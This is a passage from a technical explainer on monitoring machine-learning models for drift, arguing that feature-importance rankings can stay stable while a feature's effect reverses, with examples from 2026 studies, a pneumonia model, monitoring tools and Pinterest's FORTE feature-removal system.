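| Model retrained | ALE curves of both models on both samples | No | 480,000 |
| Each new row in a stream | Running PFI, one borrowed value per feature | Yes | 31 |
| Each new row in a stream | Running PDP | No | 600 |

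A model that makes 10,000 predictions per second would need about a minute for PFI and eight minutes for the PDPs, which is negligible if they are calculated once a year. The same model could update running PDPs for only about 16 rows per second. Muschalik and colleagues warn that computing iPDP for every feature on a fine grid may become infeasible, and suggest combining it with methods that need less computation. For example, the analyst could track running PFI for all the features and running curves for only the five most important. She could also update the curves with every tenth row and raise $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.01. The curves would still cover about the last 2,000 rows, but they would be about three times as noisy. They need little storage, since the curves for all 30 features contain only 600 heights.

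The routine is weakest in the year before the outcomes arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without outcomes, using about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud detection dataset. Monitoring without outcomes detected every injected drift that changed the features. It did not detect real drift, a change in how the features relate to the outcome, when the features' distribution stayed the same. No method that uses only the features could have detected it, and the curves of a frozen model would not have shown it either.

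The lender can detect a change sooner by recording an earlier outcome, such as whether a borrower misses a payment in the first three months. If the old model gives high earners good scores but they begin to miss more payments than low earners, the analyst has a reason to investigate nine months sooner. She would still have to confirm the change with final repayments, because early missed payments may depend on income differently than final repayment does.

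## What studies and monitoring practice show

Three studies published in 2026 tracked feature importance while data or models changed. In all three, the rankings often stayed much the same. None of them checked whether any effect had changed direction, so we can't learn from them how often a feature's effect reverses while its score stays stable. To measure that, researchers would have to collect many pairs of old and retrained models and compare every feature's scores and curves within each pair.

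### A ranking that survived model updates

In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model* (2026), Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues used a neural network to predict the pressure drop of the exhaust gas across an air preheater at a 660-megawatt power plant. The preheater uses heat from the exhaust to warm incoming air. The network's eight features were six temperatures and two oxygen readings. They trained one version on five-day batches of data from January and another on eight-day batches. Both explained about 98% of the variance in test data. Between 7 and 10 April, the daily error of each version exceeded twice its test error three times in a row, which triggered an update.

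Ashraf and colleagues tried adjusting all the network's layers, adjusting only the last layer, and combining several networks. After every kind of update, the temperature of the secondary air leaving the preheater was still the most important feature by SHAP. The sizes of the scores varied, but the order of the features stayed nearly the same. The exception was a brief rise in the importance of another air temperature, which they attribute to a shortage of data from the new operating conditions.

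They conclude that importance can stay the same despite both virtual and real drift. The features' distributions did change a great deal between January and April. The evidence for real drift is weaker, because it consists of changes in the correlations between pairs of variables, which virtual drift can also cause. Suppose repayment rises with income up to some level and then stays flat. If the lender moves into a market where everybody earns more than that, the correlation between income and repayment disappears, even though an applicant with a given income repays as before. The old network's failure in April is not conclusive evidence of real drift either, since the network may have been extrapolating to conditions that did not occur in January.

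This study shows only that the ranking stayed stable. Ashraf and colleagues take that stability as a sign that the updated models captured the process well. But the ranking could also have stayed the same if hotter secondary air had raised the predicted pressure drop before the update and lowered it afterwards. They had already computed SHAP values, so they could have checked this by plotting the signed values against the temperature. They updated the network by transfer learning, which starts from the old network's weights, and this may also have helped preserve the ranking.

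### Stable rankings on frozen models

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an isolation forest on the first 60% of 590,540 card transactions, ordered by time, and applied it unchanged to four later periods of equal size. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to any transaction that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. Ozechi explained the scores with ExIFFI, which credits a feature whenever a split on it sharply narrows the group containing the transaction. These credits are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

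In each period, the distributions of 54% to 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly. The importance rankings of neighbouring periods still had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83. Ozechi then tested whether the top features drove the anomaly score, by replacing each transaction's five most important features with their typical values from the training period. This changed the score by an average of 3.49% at first and 3.17% in the last period, a relative fall of 9.1%. Ozechi concludes that a stable ranking does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Part of the fall may reflect that importance became more spread out, since the top five features' share dropped from 18% to 17%.

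He also tested the original forest's explanations on forests retrained with newer data. Replacing the old explanations' top features changed the new forests' scores 72% to 77% as much as replacing the new forests' own top features did. The old explanations were therefore still useful, but less so than new ones. This test uses the absolute change in the score, so it doesn't distinguish replacements that raise the score from those that lower it.

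There was probably no reversed effect for the ranking to miss. Ozechi trained an ordinary fraud classifier on the first period, and its performance did not drop significantly in any later period. A classifier that is not retrained would normally do worse if an important effect had reversed. Ozechi expects the features that explain a model's outputs, or their contributions, to change when the relationship between the features and the target changes. The lender's income effect is a counterexample if "contribution" means an unsigned score.

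Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report cases where performance fell but the feature ranking did not change. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on five datasets, then distorted the features in the test data, either by adding random noise or by rescaling and shifting them. For one dataset, a United States survey of consumer spending, they also trained models on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on unaltered data from 2020, when the pandemic changed how people spent money. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and counted how many of the top five kept their positions. The table shows some of the results, with AUC in percent.

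| Test data | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top five in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending survey, 2020 | Random forest | 85.9 | 84.5 | 100% |
| Spending survey, 2020 | XGBoost | 85.6 | 82.9 | 40% |
| Spending survey, rescaled | XGBoost | 85.4 | 79.5 | 100% |
| Synthetic data, noise added | Random forest | 94.7 | 84.6 | 100% |
| Crime statistics, rescaled | Random forest | 90.2 | 81.1 | 20% |

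The top five features stayed exactly the same in nine of the 22 combinations of data, distortion and model. The most striking case was the synthetic example, where the forest lost 10 points of AUC with no change in its top five. All of these models were frozen, however, so they went on using their features as before. The results show that importance scores can stay stable while predictions get worse, but they don't test whether scores can stay stable when a feature's effect changes.

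Zafar and colleagues call their distortions covariate drift, another name for virtual drift. By the definitions used so far, adding noise to a feature also causes real drift. If a 30-year-old appears in the table as a 40-year-old but keeps the same outcome, the recorded age no longer has the same relationship with the outcome. PFI would probably have fallen for the distorted features, but the mean absolute SHAP value could not reflect the changed relationship because it doesn't use outcomes.

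In another test, they distorted age and race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags, rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the distortion, so an auditor who looked only at a top-five chart would have had no reason to suspect it.

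Zafar and colleagues propose a remedy that includes a surrogate model, a single decision tree that imitates the original model's predictions. The tree's top five features changed much more than the SHAP ranking did. But single trees often change when the data change slightly, and they did not report how much the tree changed between two undistorted samples. Their combined system raised an alert in all 22 cases, including one where the AUC fell by only 0.01 points. They say they still need to test it for false alarms.

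### Rankings that change too easily

Importance rankings can also change a lot when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 in which a model was retrained 50 times, with 5% noise added to the data each time. The rank correlation between the features' importance scores fell from 1.0 in the first round to 0.65 in the tenth and 0.18 in the 31st. The paper also compares 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and finds that the order by SHAP importance was unstable for 180 of the 435 pairs of features.

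A model can use one correlated feature in place of another, so the lender's analyst might see savings overtake income in the ranking just because the random seed changed. Besides missing changes in effects, a ranking can therefore change when the world hasn't. The Rashomon quartet showed that effect curves can do this too.

An older use of importance scores, in drift research, is to find which features have drifted. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict when a row was recorded. If such a model succeeds, the data must have changed over time, and the features it relies on are probably the ones that changed. In their main experiment, they altered between one and five features partway through streams of 1,000 rows. They then measured how well PFI ranked the altered features above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance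 and 1 is perfect.

| Change to one feature | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Values shuffled among rows | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Shuffling a feature keeps its distribution and changes only its relationship with the other columns, which included the outcome. It was the hardest change to find and the one most like a reversal in a feature whose distribution stays the same. With five shuffled features, the neural network's score was 0.51, hardly better than chance.

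Even when the method finds the right feature, it doesn't show how that feature changed. In Hinder and colleagues' example of a zoo camera, an explanation that highlights the fox in an image could mean that the fox's fur changed colour or that later images contain no foxes. They suggest using counterfactuals, which show how a similar case would look in the other period, before or after the change. For a feature such as income, comparing the model's effect curves from before and after the change would serve a similar purpose.

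### Two medical cases

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example of a feature effect with an alarming direction. It describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die by adding up a readable curve for each feature and some pairwise interactions. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave these patients intensive care, which reduced their risk. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care.

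No importance score could have revealed this problem. Asthma did help to predict survival in the data, so its PFI would have been positive, as it would be for any useful feature regardless of the direction of its effect. Doctors could spot the mistake only because they could see the direction and knew that it made no medical sense. The case concerns a single model, so it does not show a score staying stable while an effect changed.

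It could have become such a case if the hospital had acted on the predictions. Patients with asthma would have received less care, and more of them would have died. Asthma would then have predicted a higher risk, and a model retrained on the new data would have reversed the effect of asthma. The old model's PFI for asthma would have turned negative before the retraining, but only after patients had been harmed.

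During the COVID-19 pandemic, importance scores were enough to prompt an investigation of a model used for emergency-department patients, because the importance of the features had itself changed. According to Zafar and colleagues, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) tracked how the features' influence on the model's predictions changed over time and used the shifts to identify drift and emerging health risks.

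The forest-fire model described earlier is a more recent example of an effect in a suspicious direction, since its predicted damage fell slightly as temperatures rose. Cavus and colleagues compared it with other models trained on the same data, not with later versions of the same model.

### What monitoring tools compare

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and lists 60 tools. Most of the monitoring covers the system's operation, shifts in features or predictions, and safety. Only two sources describe monitoring real drift directly, although many more describe monitoring accuracy, which real drift usually reduces.

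The review defines feature attribution drift as a change in which features drive predictions, compared with a training baseline. A reversal is not attribution drift by this definition, because the same feature drives the predictions before and after. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify is one of the few tools the review cites for detecting problems through feature attributions. An analyst using it or a similar service, such as Azure Machine Learning or Google's Vertex AI, needs to know whether her configuration compares rankings, unsigned sizes or signed values.

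Suppose a monitor compares rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure from web search. If $a_{(i)}$ is the training importance of the feature that now ranks $i$-th, and $a^*_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest training importance, then

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a_{(i)} / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a^*_{(i)} / \log_2(i+1)}$$

A value of 1 means the features' order of importance has not changed. If the training scores are 4 for income, 3 for savings and 1 for age, the measure falls to 0.94 when income and savings swap places. If the effect of income reverses but its importance remains 4, the measure stays at 1. A monitor that compares the sizes of the scores would also miss the reversal.

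Keeping the signs of the SHAP values does not always help. In the lender's first example, the SHAP value of income was 5 times the income under the old model and −5 times under the new one. Incomes were symmetric around the average, so both models produced the same distribution of SHAP values. A monitor that compared only the distributions would detect no difference. If incomes were skewed, it might detect one, because the few very large values would change from positive to negative.

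A better signal is the correlation between income and its signed SHAP value, which would go from +1 to −1. It takes almost no extra computation once the SHAP values exist. But like any single measure of slope, it would miss a symmetric U-shaped curve turning upside down.

Some researchers deliberately discard the sign of SHAP values. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring method for mobile networks that computes SHAP values when the features' distributions have shifted and otherwise uses a faster score available only for tree models. On network data, this reduced the running time from 1,488 to 674 seconds. The researchers note that SHAP values show direction, but they take absolute values because they are interested in overall contribution and because the faster score is always positive. This is reasonable for their purpose,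 but the method can't report that a feature's effect has reversed. If the relationship with the outcome changes while the features' distributions stay the same, the method will use the faster score, so there will be no signed values to check later.

An analyst can test her monitor without reading its code. She makes a copy of the model and has it replace each applicant's income with the income at the opposite percentile before predicting, so an income at the 10th percentile becomes the income at the 90th. This reverses a rising or falling effect. She then gives the monitor the copy's predictions and explanations for the same applicants. If the monitor raises no alarm, she should not count on it to detect a real reversal.

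Evidence that monitoring tools work is limited. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, only nine evaluate it in live use, and only two report user studies. It matters to dashboard designers whether people who see an unchanged importance chart conclude that the model's behaviour is unchanged, but accuracy tests of drift detectors don't measure this. Researchers could show participants importance charts and feature-effect curves from models with known changes and count how many changes they notice.

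### Removing unused features

The direction of a feature's effect does not matter for some decisions. For example, a company with thousands of features may only want to know which ones it can delete. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. The company runs hundreds of recommendation models, each with tens to thousands of features, and every feature costs money to collect, store and process.

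FORTE computes permutation importance for every feature of a model each day. It selects features whose importance is low on average, is not rising and stays near the bottom of the ranking, then shuffles groups of these features together. If a group passes this test, engineers retrain the model without it. Some of the retrained models then serve real users in an A/B test against the current model.

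Arun and colleagues tried removing 32, 48 or 59 of the 111 features in a model that predicts how relevant an image is to a search. All three versions passed the tests on stored data, but the version without 59 features made a secondary measure worse in the A/B test, so Pinterest removed 48 features, or 43%. Removing only eight features from a larger ranking model cut its trainable parameters by 30%, let it handle 20% to 25% more requests, and saved hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in training costs.

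Drawing effect curves for all these features would have added little. If shuffling a feature doesn't change the model's accuracy, and a model retrained without it does just as well, the company can delete the feature whatever the shape of its curve.

The system is also fast enough for daily use, because it loads the model and data once for all the features. With three million rows, each additional feature takes 41 seconds instead of 45 minutes. FORTE shuffles each feature only once, which works because the tables are large. Averaging over $R$ shuffles divides the variance of the score by $R$, but adding rows also reduces it. In a test with ten times as many rows, the typical standard deviation fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, close to the 3.2 that ten shuffles would give. For the same amount of computation, one shuffle of 150,000 rows also gave a more accurate ranking than ten shuffles of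 15,000. An analyst with a small table should still average over several shuffles.

Individual scores were not reliable enough to decide which features to remove. Arun and colleagues took 189 features or small groups of features that had not reduced the accuracy of one prediction when shuffled separately. The separate results added up to a 6.6% improvement in AUC, but shuffling them all together improved it by 3.1%. Shuffling them all also made a different prediction by the same model 3.8% worse on another accuracy measure, so a feature can look useless for one of a model's tasks and still matter for another.

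A FORTE score is negative if shuffling the feature makes the model less accurate, and positive if shuffling makes it more accurate. The system treats features with scores near or above zero as candidates for removal. A score well above zero deserves more caution, because it can mean that the model has the feature's effect wrong.

The lender's frozen model after the reversal from $2x$ to $-2x$ is an example. Income would be a candidate for removal under FORTE's rule. Retraining without it would cut the average loss from 17 to 5, which would look like a success, but retraining with it would cut the loss to 1. Frequent retraining makes this mistake less likely. To rule it out, the analyst can retrain one model with the feature and one without it on the same new data, and delete the feature only if the two perform equally well.
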